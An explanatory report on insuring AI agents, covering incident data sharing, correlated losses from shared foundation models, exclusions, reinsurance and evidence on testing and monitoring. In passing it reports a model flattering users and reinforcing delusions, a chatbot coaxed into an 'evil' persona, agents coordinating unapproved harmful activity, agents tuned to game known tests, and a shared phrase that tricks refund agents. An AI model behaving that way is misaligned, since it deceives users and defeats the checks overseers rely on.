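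Competition is one obstacle to sharing claims data. The McCarran-Ferguson Act allows insurers in the United States to pool this data, so Trout and colleagues blame insurers' reluctance to give up a pricing advantage. They argue that insurers gain little from hoarding data that will soon be out of date. But data that ages quickly is most valuable when it is new, so insurers may be willing to share data on old incidents while withholding data on the recent ones, which others need most.

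Confidentiality is another obstacle. Trout and colleagues consider anonymous reporting a solvable engineering problem and point to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from across the aviation industry. Anonymity may be harder to protect in AI at first because there are so few serious incidents. A report that gives the date, model, tools and size of a loss could easily identify the company, but an underwriter would learn much less without those details. Reviewers of their paper also warned that detailed reporting could become a burden for companies that only use AI.

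### Test results as evidence in court

Companies may also avoid testing or reporting because the results could help somebody sue them. American courts often assess negligence with the Hand formula, under which a company is careless if

cost of a precaution < harm that the precaution would prevent

Suppose a test shows that the customer-service agent is likely to disclose data 1,000 times a year, and that a $50,000 identity check would halve that number. Based on the figures in the premium example, the check would prevent about $96,000 of claims. If the retailer reads the test report, does nothing and then leaks a customer's address, the customer's lawyer can use the report to fill in both sides of the formula.

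According to Trout and colleagues, companies and insurers sometimes find lawyers more useful than safety engineers for limiting liability, and insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information. A retailer might, for example, have its lawyers commission the test to claim legal privilege over the report. But sharing the report with an insurer could weaken that claim, and a secret report cannot support a lower premium or help other companies avoid the faults it describes.

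Tests can also help a retailer defend itself. A retailer that found the problem, installed the check and retested the agent has good evidence of reasonable care, even if a disclosure still happens. It is in the worst position if it has a report of a serious fault and no record of a response. An insurer can encourage testing by promising not to raise the premium during the policy year for a problem that the customer finds and fixes within an agreed time.

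Certification alone will rarely decide a court case. Trout and colleagues expect American courts to cite the NIST framework more often than ISO 42001, as they already do with the two organisations' cybersecurity guidance, probably because NIST's documents are free and come from a government agency. A retailer may therefore want to organise its records around the NIST framework even if its insurer asks for certification to another standard. Under some proposals, courts would presume that a certified company had taken proper care. That would reduce legal uncertainty but also protect companies that met a weak or outdated standard.

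### What the new state laws require

Trout and colleagues doubt that voluntary schemes will ever persuade developers to reveal embarrassing near misses, and want governments to require reports of severe incidents. Three American states have begun to do so for the largest developers. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required incident reports within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news service The Paypers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

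A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Those audits begin in 2028.

These laws could help an insurer judge the developer of the customer-service agent's foundation model, but they do not require the retailer to report a wrong refund or a leaked address. Insurers may also not see all the reports. The EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but Trout and colleagues expect much of that information to go only to regulators. For ordinary deployments, the reporting duties in an insurer's own policies will probably remain its best source of incident information.

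## What if many insured systems depend on the same model?

If an insurer covers the customer-service agent and 999 other companies' agents that use the same foundation model, one faulty release of that model could bring claims from all 1,000 customers in the same week. The insurer could be unprepared for this even if it received every incident report its customers wrote. It could also run out of money even if it had priced each policy correctly. All figures for this insurer and its customers are illustrative.

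### How one failure reaches many policies

Trout and colleagues cite estimates that three model providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for over 80 per cent of deployments. Three cloud companies supply roughly 60 per cent of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents need.

A shared model can cause losses without breaking down. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because many users found that the model flattered them and reinforced delusions. A shared model can also become unavailable. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum's *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a framework from the risk-modelling firm CyberCube, gives the example of Claude Fable 5. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw it in June 2026, three days after its release, and it returned on 1 July.

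Shared tools create the same exposure. Researchers found a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that could have leaked customer records from every agent on the platform. A court ruling that widened liability for AI errors would affect even companies that share no technology.

Agents can also spread problems to one another. In early 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot found those posts in its searches, which made the persona easier to trigger. Shoppers' agents could similarly share a phrase that wins undeserved refunds from many retailers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, cite a more serious case, the 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents coordinated harmful activity that no operator had approved.

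Some features of the market limit the damage. According to Trout and colleagues, most application developers keep a backup model from another provider, and providers fix flaws quickly. In 2025 analysts at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter argued that AI was not yet a single point of failure, a shared technology whose breakdown could disrupt many companies. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* reports that CyberCube agreed, because too few companies depended on AI for enough of their revenue. But CyberCube's 2026 framework treats AI as a single point of failure, probably because companies now rely on it more.

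### Why selling more policies does not help

Suppose each of the 1,000 policies expects $20,000 of losses in an ordinary year and $200,000 in a year when the shared model fails, which has a 2 per cent chance. The expected loss per policy is

0.98 × $20,000 + 0.02 × $200,000 = $23,600

The average loss across the policies varies for two reasons. Each company has its own good and bad luck, which pooling evens out. The shared failure moves every policy's expected loss at once, so pooling does nothing to reduce it. If s is the standard deviation of one company's own luck, n the number of policies, q the chance of a shared failure and D the extra loss per policy when it happens, then

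variance of the average loss = s²/n + q(1 − q)D²

As n grows, the first term disappears and the second stays the same. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* derives this limit for AI agents. In the example, the standard deviation cannot fall below

√(0.02 × 0.98) × $180,000 = $25,200

The table assumes that each company's own luck has a standard deviation of $100,000.

| Policies | Standard deviation of the average loss, no shared failure | With the shared failure |
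|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $103,100 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $27,100 |
| 1,000 | $3,200 | $25,400 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $25,200 |

An insurer that sets aside exactly the expected loss collects $23.6 million a year for claims. In an ordinary year it has $3.6 million left over. In a year when the model fails, it owes $200 million and is $176.4 million short, which equals 49 years of that surplus. If the model fails in the third year, the insurer needs other money to pay the claims. At the 6 per cent yearly cost of capital from the mammogram example, keeping $176.4 million available would add about $10,600 to each policy's price, or 45 per cent of its expected loss.

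If the chance of a shared failure were 5 per cent instead of 2, the expected loss per policy would rise to $29,000, but the insurer would still owe $200 million in a year when the failure happened. An insurer can therefore limit its loss from a shared failure even if it cannot estimate how likely the failure is.

### Would different models fail together?

The insurer could spread its policies evenly across three providers. If each provider had a 2 per cent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the lower limit on the standard deviation would fall from $25,200 to about $14,500. One provider's failure would cost about $80 million instead of $200 million, but the chance of at least one failure in a year would rise to almost 6 per cent.

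Experiments suggest that errors are correlated even across different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

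Shared errors also weaken backups that rely on a vote. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs written by 12 models for 224 problems. Letting five programs vote raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 per cent, less than half the gain that independent errors would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible gain.

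In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. Including weaker models probably also lowered the vote's score, so shared errors may not explain the whole difference.

Copies of one model add very little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents on the same model. The adjustment used earlier for repeated test runs then gives

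10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

so ten such agents were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

These figures depend on how many shared failures would be expected by chance. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two unrelated models will both tend to fail on hard questions, so a comparison that ignores difficulty exaggerates their similarity. An insurer also needs to distinguish mistakes that models share from events that cause losses at many companies in the same year. If every model misreads the same unusual refund request, each retailer suffers a few errors every year, and the insurer can use ordinary testing to include them in the price. For many companies to have an unusually bad year together, something has to change for all of them at once, such as a new release or a newly discovered attack. None of these experiments measured how often such changes happen.

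Comparing how models write can help a company choose a backup. Tieman and Markou measured how differently 38 models write by checking how well pairs of their answers to open-ended prompts compress together. Pairs of models that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten groups of unrelated test questions, although the link was modest. Groups of five models chosen for these differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. Since the method needs only the models' answers, an insurer could use it to check whether a customer's second provider offers much protection.

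### What testing can and cannot measure

Current tests mostly examine one system at a time. According to Global Reinsurance, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned that these tests do not assess whether failures in a widely used model would affect many policyholders at once. An insurer could begin to measure this risk by giving the same 3,000 conversations to several customers' agents.

Suppose two retailers' agents each fail 12 of them. If the failures were unrelated, the expected number of conversations that both agents fail would be

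12 × 12 / 3,000 = 0.048

Five shared failures would therefore be far more than chance predicts. The insurer should compare this overlap with the overlap between agents on different models, because some conversations are harder for any agent. If only agents on the same model fail together, the model is the more likely cause. If agents on different models also fail together, the insurer may have found a weakness that switching providers would not fix.

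The insurer also needs a register of which policies depend on which model version, backup, cloud company and payment tool. When a provider announces a fault, the insurer can add up the limits on the affected policies the same day. Laux and colleagues explain why the insurer cannot build this register from outside. A scan may reveal that a company uses Claude, but not whether Claude drafts its emails or pays its refunds.

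In fault scenarios, the tester can switch off the main model or replace it with a deliberately faulty one to see how much of the damage each customer can contain. A backup that has never handled a full day's traffic may fail, particularly if thousands of other companies switch to it in the same hour. If half of the 1,000 companies could contain a model failure completely, the average loss in a failure year would fall from $200,000 to $110,000, and the lower limit on the standard deviation would halve to $12,600.

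No test can establish the 2 per cent yearly chance of a shared failure, because such a failure has not happened yet and may have a cause that nobody has thought of. Even if the technology stayed the same, the insurer would need 148 years without a shared failure to be 95 per cent confident that the yearly chance was below 2 per cent. Adding policies would not shorten the wait, because they would all cover the same years.

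Trout and colleagues are more hopeful. They note that by the 1970s nuclear insurers had rated the risk of accidents remarkably accurately despite having very little data, and they credit the insurers' engineers and site inspections. But reactor engineers could trace how known parts might fail and how those failures might combine. Nobody can yet do this for a foundation model, so the insurer should treat its 2 per cent figure as an assumption and check that it could survive if the figure is wrong.

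### Could an adjuster enforce an upstream exclusion?

The simplest protection is for insurers to exclude losses caused by the foundation model, as many now do or are considering. The claims adjuster then has to separate the model's contribution to a loss from that of the company's own setup.

Suppose a provider releases a new version of its model in May, and the customer-service agent starts refunding orders that are too old to qualify. The adjuster reruns one failed conversation 200 times in each of four combinations. The plain setup contains only the refund tool and the refund policy. It includes the policy because a model can't break a policy it hasn't been given.

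| Setup | Bad refunds with the old version | Bad refunds with the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's full setup | 1 | 34 |
| Plain setup | 0 | 3 |

The first row suggests that the new version caused the loss, since the retailer changed nothing, while the second column suggests that the retailer's setup did, since the new version rarely fails without it. Both explanations are right, because the failure required the new version and the setup together. Trout and colleagues would also check the retrieved documents, any data used to train the model further, and whether the prompt put inappropriate pressure on the model. Those checks could identify the faulty instruction, but which cause counts would still depend on the wording of the policy.

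The adjuster also cannot fill in the table if the evidence is gone because the provider has repaired the fault or retired the old version. A fault in the provider's servers, like Anthropic's in August 2025, might leave no evidence in the model itself. Insurers generally have to prove that an exclusion applies, so an unclear result favours the retailer. The exclusion also gives the retailer a reason to blame its own prompt, which could hurt the retailer if a customer sues.

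An exclusion based on the number of companies affected would be easier to apply. It might take effect only when the same release causes the same kind of error at 50 or more policyholders within a month. The insurer could check this against its register, and would still cover a model error that harmed only one retailer. But the retailer's cover would then depend on what happened to other policyholders, and it would lose that cover when the shared model failed widely.

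### Sharing the cost of a failure year

Limits cap the insurer's loss without anyone having to prove its cause, but only if they apply to the shared event. With a limit of $10 million per policy, 1,000 policies could still cost the insurer $10 billion. If the insurer instead capped losses from any one model failure at $50,000 per policy, the total it pays in the failure year would fall from $200 million to at most $70 million, including $20 million of ordinary losses. Its customers would bear the other $130 million or more.

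Waiting periods work similarly for outages. Amazon's cloud service failed for 15 to 16 hours in October 2025, while most cyber policies had waiting periods of 8 to 12 hours, according to Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M*. Carrier Management reported that CyberCube called the event "well within insurers' expectations". A waiting period does not limit losses from an agent that stays online and makes mistakes.

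Reinsurance brings in more capital. The insurer might keep the first $40 million of losses in a failure year and buy cover for the next $160 million. The reinsurer would pay $3.2 million a year on average, but it would charge more than that because it may have sold the same cover to ten insurers, in which case one failure would cost it $1.6 billion.

Companies could also form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Leung and colleagues consider this plausible in sectors where members use AI in similar ways. But if all the members used the same model, the mutual would face the same $25,200 limit as any other insurer and would need outside cover for a shared failure. Trout and colleagues propose a mutual for frontier AI developers, modelled on one that American nuclear operators use. It would have too few members to spread much risk, so its main value would be to give them a reason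 to inspect one another and pay for safety research.

Catastrophe bonds transfer risk to investors, who lose their money if a defined event occurs. Leung and colleagues say that such bonds do not yet exist for AI because nobody has agreed on a trigger. A fault in a model may have no clear start or scale, unlike a hurricane, which has a date and a measured wind speed. An outage is easy to measure but might not match the insured losses. As of June 2026, Leung and colleagues had found no public product that covered one model failure across many insurers' policies.

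A government can promise to pay for losses above a set level. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry jointly covers about $13 billion more, and the government comes third. The industry's joint coverage gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. The US backstop for terrorism insurance, which Trout and colleagues call a straight subsidy, seems to have encouraged less care. Leung and colleagues expect a government backstop for AI to come last, after a large shared loss has made the need obvious.

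### Which catastrophes are too large for private insurers?

Laux and colleagues sort possible AI catastrophes into six families:

- Legal exposure from how a model was designed or trained
- Wrong or harmful output that a person acts on
- Bad decisions that the AI carries out itself
- Physical harm, for example from robots or vehicles
- Attacks that use or exploit AI
- Failure, compromise or withdrawal of shared AI technology

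They count the last among the most systemic because it could affect every user of a model at once. The framework helps insurers identify which of their policies might pay out, but it contains no probabilities or loss estimates. Trout and colleagues want scenarios with both, such as the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years. Until modellers produce them, estimates for other disasters give a sense of scale.

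| Event | Estimated loss | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon cloud outage, 2025 | $38 million to $581 million | Insured losses |
| Extreme cloud outage, 2017 scenario | $15 billion to $121 billion | Global impact |
| Natural catastrophes, average year | $171 billion | Insured losses |
| Natural catastrophes, 1-in-250-year level | $606 billion | Insured losses |
| Cyber attack on a payments system, 2023 scenario | $3.5 trillion | Global economic losses |
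| Covid-19 in the US | Over $10 trillion | Direct health-related losses |

The natural catastrophe figures come from a Verisk model reported by Carrier Management, and the Covid figure comes from Trout and colleagues. The payments scenario comes from Lloyd's (2023), and Actuarial Review's *Amazon AWS and Microsoft AFD Outages* cites the older Lloyd's estimate for the cloud.

Insurers and reinsurers can easily pay for the $200 million failure year in the example. They could probably also pay for an outage or faulty release at a major provider that cost a few billion dollars, if policies capped losses from a single event. A pandemic engineered with AI, a collapse of critical infrastructure, or a loss of control over advanced AI could cost far more than private insurers hold.

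The boundary is probably well below $606 billion. Insurers built up their capital over decades to cover storms and earthquakes, and they still need it for those risks. An AI catastrophe could also shrink that capital. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading AI-related companies produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch. A failure that destroyed confidence in those companies would reduce the value of insurers' investments just as the claims arrived.

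The attacks of 11 September 2001 show what can happen when nobody has agreed beforehand who pays. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that lost lives and property accounted for about $56 billion of roughly $150 billion in economic losses, in today's money. Fear kept consumers away, and insurers added terrorism exclusions. Bank loans required cover that companies could no longer buy, which grounded flights and stopped construction. If insurers stopped covering AI in the same way, companies with sound agents might have to switch them off.

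## Do testing and monitoring reduce losses?

Insurers would have less reason to stop covering AI after a disaster if they knew that testing and monitoring reduced losses. Testing and monitoring might reduce losses because test results predict claims, because monitoring makes companies more careful, or because insurers' requirements make AI systems safer. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, an insurer could use test scores to turn away the riskiest AI agents, which would lower its own claims but leave those agents in use.

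| Claim | Convincing evidence | Evidence that could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tests predict claims | Scores from before the policy began, set against later claims over the same version | Scores for a version that the company soon replaced |
| Monitoring changes behaviour | The same companies with and without monitoring | Companies that volunteered, compared with those that did not |
| Requirements make systems safer | Losses at companies that had to meet a requirement, compared with similar companies that did not | Lower claims at an insurer that rejects risky customers |

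### Matching claims to test scores

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI claims with earlier test scores. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* gives the basic reason: "systematic agent-insurance claim histories do not yet exist". Xu and colleagues instead used cyber claims to see which costs make up a loss, software companies' accounts of their own failures to see how systems break, and public AI incidents to see what kinds of harm occur. None of these records shows how often an insured agent causes a claim.

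An insurer that tests its customers' agents could make the comparison itself. Suppose one group of agents fails 0.4 per cent of test conversations and another fails 0.2 per cent, and claims are proportional to these rates, averaging 10 a year per company in the first group and 5 in the second. (These and all other figures for the customer-service agent are illustrative.) Even if the share of errors that become claims varied between companies as much as the premium example assumed, the insurer would need only about 10 companies in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference from one year's claims. If companies in the first group instead averaged one claim every 10 years and those in the second one every 20, it would need about 470 in each group. Most AI policies are probably closer to the second case.

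The insurer would also have to wait for late claims and leave out any that arose after a model change. It would have to insure some agents that tested badly, because if it rejected them all, it would never learn whether they would have cost more.

### The cyber insurance record

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, because the technology changes quickly and some insurers scan their customers' systems throughout the year. Trout and colleagues argue that this monitoring reduces losses. Their main evidence is the loss ratios (claims paid divided by premiums earned) of the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups from 2018 to 2024. The quartile of groups with the lowest ratios was consistently more than 20 per cent below the market average. Its ratio fell as low as 16 per cent, while the worst quartile's reached 101 per cent. The gap grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during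 a surge in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files or steal its data and demand payment. Trout and colleagues take the wider gap as a sign that better underwriting and loss control lead to fewer and smaller claims.

The quartiles can't show that, because insurers are sorted into them by loss ratio. Some gap between the best and worst quartiles would appear even if every insurer were equally good. If chance alone gave 20 identical insurers loss ratios with a standard deviation of 22 points, the best five would average about 53 points less than the worst five. A standard deviation of 30 points would produce a gap of about 73. Chance probably played a larger part in 2020, since a few very large ransomware claims can sharply raise one insurer's loss ratio without affecting another's. A fairer test would rank insurers by how much loss-control work they did in one year and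 compare their loss ratios in the next.

Loss ratios also depend on price. If two insurers each pay $6 million in claims, and one collects $10 million in premiums and the other $20 million, their loss ratios are 60 and 30 per cent, even though their customers are equally safe. Trout and colleagues attribute the later narrowing of the gap to higher premiums, but they argue that pricing cannot explain all the variation, and that careful selection, security requirements and advice to customers must also matter. This is plausible, and specialist insurers that combine cover with loss-control services, such as Corvus and Beazley, also report low loss ratios. But careful selection can lower one insurer's claims just by sending risky companies to another.

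Trout and colleagues also cite figures from Germany, where cyber losses at insured companies rose by about 70 per cent over four years while the economic impact of cybercrime rose by 250 per cent. They call this a survey of German businesses, but their source, Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025), attributes the 70 per cent to "insurance industry figures" and links to cybercrime charts from Bitkom, a German trade association. The two percentages therefore seem to measure different things. If the 250 per cent includes harm that cyber policies do not cover, insured losses could have grown more slowly even if insured companies were no safer. Selection is a problem here too. Tresa Stephens, who runs Allianz's North American cyber business, says in the full report that companies that buy cyber insurance "tend to be risk aware", so many would probably have invested in security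 anyway.

Allianz received about 300 cyber claims in the first half of 2025, much the same as a year earlier, but their overall severity fell by more than half. Allianz Commercial thinks the likely reasons are its customers' investment in security, detection and response, and ransomware trends that favour well-protected companies. In its illustrative example, an attack on a manufacturer costs €20,000 if staff contain it early and €20 million if it spreads. Early containment can therefore reduce severity even if the number of claims stays the same.

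Some of the improvement may have come from attackers moving to other companies. Michael Daum, Allianz's head of cyber claims, says that attackers are turning to companies with weaker protection, and that the firms that respond to incidents for Allianz are busy mostly with uninsured and smaller businesses. Better security at insured companies would then reduce those companies' losses more than it reduces crime overall. Preventing an AI agent's accidental errors would not shift them to other companies, but a fraudster who can no longer trick one retailer's refund agent can try another retailer's.

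Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt whether cyber insurers make their customers more secure. The sceptics they cite include Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 paper *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* draws lessons for AI from cybersecurity. Trout and colleagues accept several of the problems they cite from that paper, including cyber insurers' struggle to share incident data and agree on minimum controls. Insurance may also encourage some attacks, because criminals profit more from victims whose insurers help pay the ransom.

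The reasons to doubt that testing and monitoring reduce losses seem stronger than the evidence from loss ratios. Some cyber insurers had much lower losses per dollar of premium than others, and the cyber record suggests that preparation limits damage, but nobody has separated the effect of insurers' requirements from the effects of price, selection and luck.

### Drivers who agreed to monitoring

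Car insurance offers better evidence about monitoring. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied a voluntary programme in which a large US car insurer tracked drivers for a short period in exchange for a possible discount. The data covered more than a million customers from 2012 to 2016, according to NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market*. Safer drivers were more likely to join, and those who joined became 30 per cent safer while the insurer monitored them.

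Suppose 100 ordinary drivers have 10 crashes a year, while 100 drivers who join a monitoring programme would have had 8 without it. If monitoring cuts their crashes by 30 per cent, they have 5.6. Comparing the two groups would suggest that monitoring reduced crashes by 44 per cent, but it prevented only 2.4 of the 4.4 crashes that separate them. The other 2 are due to safer drivers being more likely to join. The insurer gains from both effects, but only the change in behaviour makes the roads safer.

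This is strong evidence that monitoring can change behaviour, at least among volunteers who hope for a discount. Drivers who had no choice might respond differently. The 30 per cent figure also covers only the period of tracking. A retailer that knew its insurer would monitor its AI agent for only the first three months might likewise assign extra reviewers for that period and then move them elsewhere.

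Another weakness of the comparison with AI is that a driver can slow down the same day, whereas people have to improve the customer-service agent by editing its prompt, restricting its tools or reviewing its refunds. Monitoring would reduce losses only if the discount were worth more than that work costs.

Jin and Vasserman estimate that the programme produced large gains for both the insurer and its customers, although many drivers were reluctant to join and the insurer had to offer large discounts. In their economic model, letting drivers take their data to other insurers would give the insurer less reason to collect it, which would reduce monitoring and leave consumers worse off. Proposals to pool data on AI incidents could face a similar problem, since an insurer may spend less on monitoring if it must share what it learns. Pooling only claims and incidents, and letting each insurer keep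 its own monitoring data, would weaken that effect.

### Liability claims against driverless cars

The driverless-taxi company Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re have twice compared liability claims against Waymo's cars with those against human drivers (announced in Waymo, 2023 and Waymo, 2024).

| | First comparison | Second comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 3.8 million | 25.3 million |
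| Cities | San Francisco and Phoenix | The same two, plus Los Angeles and Austin |
| Property damage claims | Significantly less frequent than for human drivers | 9, against 78 expected from human drivers |
| Bodily injury claims | 0 | 2, against 26 expected |

The human baseline in the second comparison came from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo had few claims in total, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The 95 per cent ranges for the reductions are about 78 to 95 per cent for property damage and 72 to 99 per cent for injuries. The first comparison, which covered 3.8 million miles, was much weaker evidence on its own. At the human injury rate used in the second, human drivers would have had about four injury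 claims over that distance, and a fleet no safer than them would have had none about 2 per cent of the time.

Waymo's cars also did better than recent models with driver-assistance technology, so the result is less likely to reflect only the cars being newer. Both injury claims were still open when Waymo published the figures.

Waymo has an interest in the result. Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* describes the project as a "non-paid partnership", which removes one concern about Swiss Re's independence. But a reinsurer may hope to do business with companies that run driverless cars. Regular comparisons by an insurer with no connection to Waymo would be more persuasive.

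The insurance claims are good evidence that Waymo's cars caused less insured damage than human drivers. They don't show that testing or monitoring was the reason, because neither comparison matched claims to test scores or included a similar fleet without monitoring. They also don't support Lemonade's half-price rate for Tesla's software, which is a different system with a person at the wheel.

Driving is also a much easier case than general-purpose agents:

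- **Exposure:** A mile is a fairly consistent unit. One conversation may concern a late parcel and the next a stolen account.
- **Harm:** A crash is usually obvious, while a customer may never learn that an agent gave a wrong answer.
- **Baseline:** Insurers have billions of miles of human driving for comparison. Few companies keep comparable records of their staff's mistakes in customer service.
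- **Control:** Waymo runs its own fleet and software. Thousands of retailers can put different prompts, tools and permissions around the same foundation model.

The customer-service agent's insurer could get a similar comparison by asking the retailer to send a random share of conversations to human staff and have the same reviewers grade the staff's and the agent's conversations. This would at least show whether the agent makes more harmful errors than the people it replaces.

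### Have AI incidents become rarer?

AIUC estimates that incidents per unit of use, the closest thing to a crash rate for AI, fell by about 80 per cent from 2023 to 2025. Trout and colleagues describe the two indices behind this estimate. The incident index averages four series: incidents in a public database, OpenAI's disclosures about content and misuse, similar disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits over generative AI. The usage index combines the number of people who use Gemini and ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, the tokens that models process, and business spending on model access, which counts twice.

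AIUC recalculated the ratio without each series in turn, and it still fell to between 11 and 31 per cent of its 2023 level. When AIUC left out two series at a time, the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. In the exception, which relied only on the companies' disclosures, the incident index rose 146-fold, largely because the data for 2023 were incomplete. These checks show that the fall does not depend on any one series, but they can't correct for an index that includes the wrong things.

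Many of the incidents that the companies disclose have little to do with AI errors. They include banned accounts and reports of child sexual abuse material, so the counts partly measure how often people misuse AI and how often the company catches them. An insurer can learn almost nothing from those counts about how often a retailer's AI will issue wrong refunds.

Trout and colleagues suspect that journalists and volunteers report a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes routine. If that share halved across the whole index between 2023 and 2025, the true ratio would have fallen to about 39 per cent rather than 20. Usage may also be overstated, because newer reasoning models can use many more tokens for a slightly better answer.

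The one comparison that uses a single company's data for both parts of the ratio shows a much smaller change. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12 per cent. Better detection could have hidden a larger improvement, but most of the 80 per cent fall may also come from combining dissimilar data series.

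AI may well have become safer per use, and benchmark results also suggest this. But with only three yearly figures, the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The data also do not separate systems that were tested, monitored or insured from those that were not, so even a precise figure would not show whether insurance had helped.

### A simulated market with and without insurance

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, published in August 2026, simulates the same economy with and without AI insurance. A small language model makes decisions for 300 invented firms over 300 days, including whether to use AI, which vendor to choose and whether to buy cover. The AI failures are partly real, since they draw on 68,058 runs in which an AI agent carried out office tasks, such as editing documents and deleting files, in an isolated workspace. Software converted the agent's mistakes into dollar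 losses by fixed rules.

Each version ran three times, with matching random conditions. On average, 84 per cent of firms were using AI at the end when insurance was available, compared with 75 per cent when it was not. Across the three runs, there were 4 bankruptcies in total with insurance and 13 without it.

These results come from a simulation, not from real companies. They depend on the simulated premiums, the rules that turn mistakes into losses, and a language model's simulation of how managers respond to risk. The direction of the results is plausible, since insurance moves money from firms that had no loss to firms that might otherwise fail.

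The simulation cannot show whether insurance makes companies more careful, because the researchers held moral hazard and adverse selection constant. If each firm using AI caused the same amount of harm in both versions, the higher adoption rate would mean about 13 per cent more total harm by the end of the simulation, although fewer firms went bankrupt from it.

### Can insurers act as regulators?

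In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when buying insurance reduces harm compared with companies facing lawsuits and market pressure uninsured. An insurer can counter moral hazard by setting deductibles, inspecting customers, basing prices on each customer's risk, and refusing to insure careless companies. Harm falls only if these measures reduce it by more than moral hazard increases it.

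AIUC, Trout's employer, did not fund the research but benefits if policymakers see insurers as useful regulators. The paper nevertheless acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, failed to agree on common requirements, and encouraged box-ticking.

Insurance can help most when companies otherwise have too little reason to be careful. Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets sells an agent that has a 2 per cent yearly chance of causing a $5 million data breach. A $50,000 safeguard would remove that risk and prevent an average of $100,000 in losses a year. But the start-up can lose no more than its $1 million, so it would save an average of only $20,000 a year and would not buy the safeguard. An insurer that covered the full $5 million would charge at least $100,000 more a year without the safeguard, so the insured start-up would save money by buying it.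 But the start-up has little reason to buy such a large policy unless a customer or the law requires one.

Anaesthesia is one of the best historical examples of insurers improving safety. According to Trout and colleagues, malpractice premiums rose sharply in the 1970s, and insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists responded by studying confidential claims together and developing safer practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 per cent for doctors who adopted them. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though other advances in medicine probably contributed. The malpractice insurers had specific practices to reward and claims data to support them, while AI insurers have little of either.

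Price competition can undo this kind of progress. The $50,000 identity check from the negligence example would cut the customer-service agent's expected claims from $200,000 to about $104,000. An insurer that requires the check could charge $160,000, so the retailer would pay $210,000 including the check, compared with a $308,000 premium without it. Competition between insurers that price correctly therefore favours the safer agent. But if a rival trying to gain market share offers cover for $200,000 without requiring the check, the retailer saves $10,000 by switching. The rival's premium only covers expected claims and leaves nothing for expenses, so it will eventually have to rise, but the agent runs without the check until then.

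Trout and colleagues think something similar happened in cyber insurance. When cover was cheap and competition was strong, insurers had little power to insist on controls such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Insisting on these controls earlier might have reduced the ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers and industry bodies to press insurers to adopt minimum requirements, so that careful insurers do not lose customers to less strict competitors.

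Minimum requirements help only while they still measure safety, and a company can tune its agent to pass a known test. The insurer can catch this through monitoring. Suppose agents used to fail test conversations and graded live conversations at the same rate, but now fail 0.1 per cent of the test conversations and 0.4 per cent of the live ones. The test has then become too easy to game or no longer resembles real use, and the insurer should replace it and stop giving discounts for passing the old one.

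Trout expects insurers to achieve much less for small risks and for harm to a product's own customers, because companies already risk losing business when their products fail. Most of the customer-service agent's wrong refunds fall into these categories. Disclosures are a better target for insurers' requirements, because customers may not discover them and a large breach could cost more than a small company can pay.

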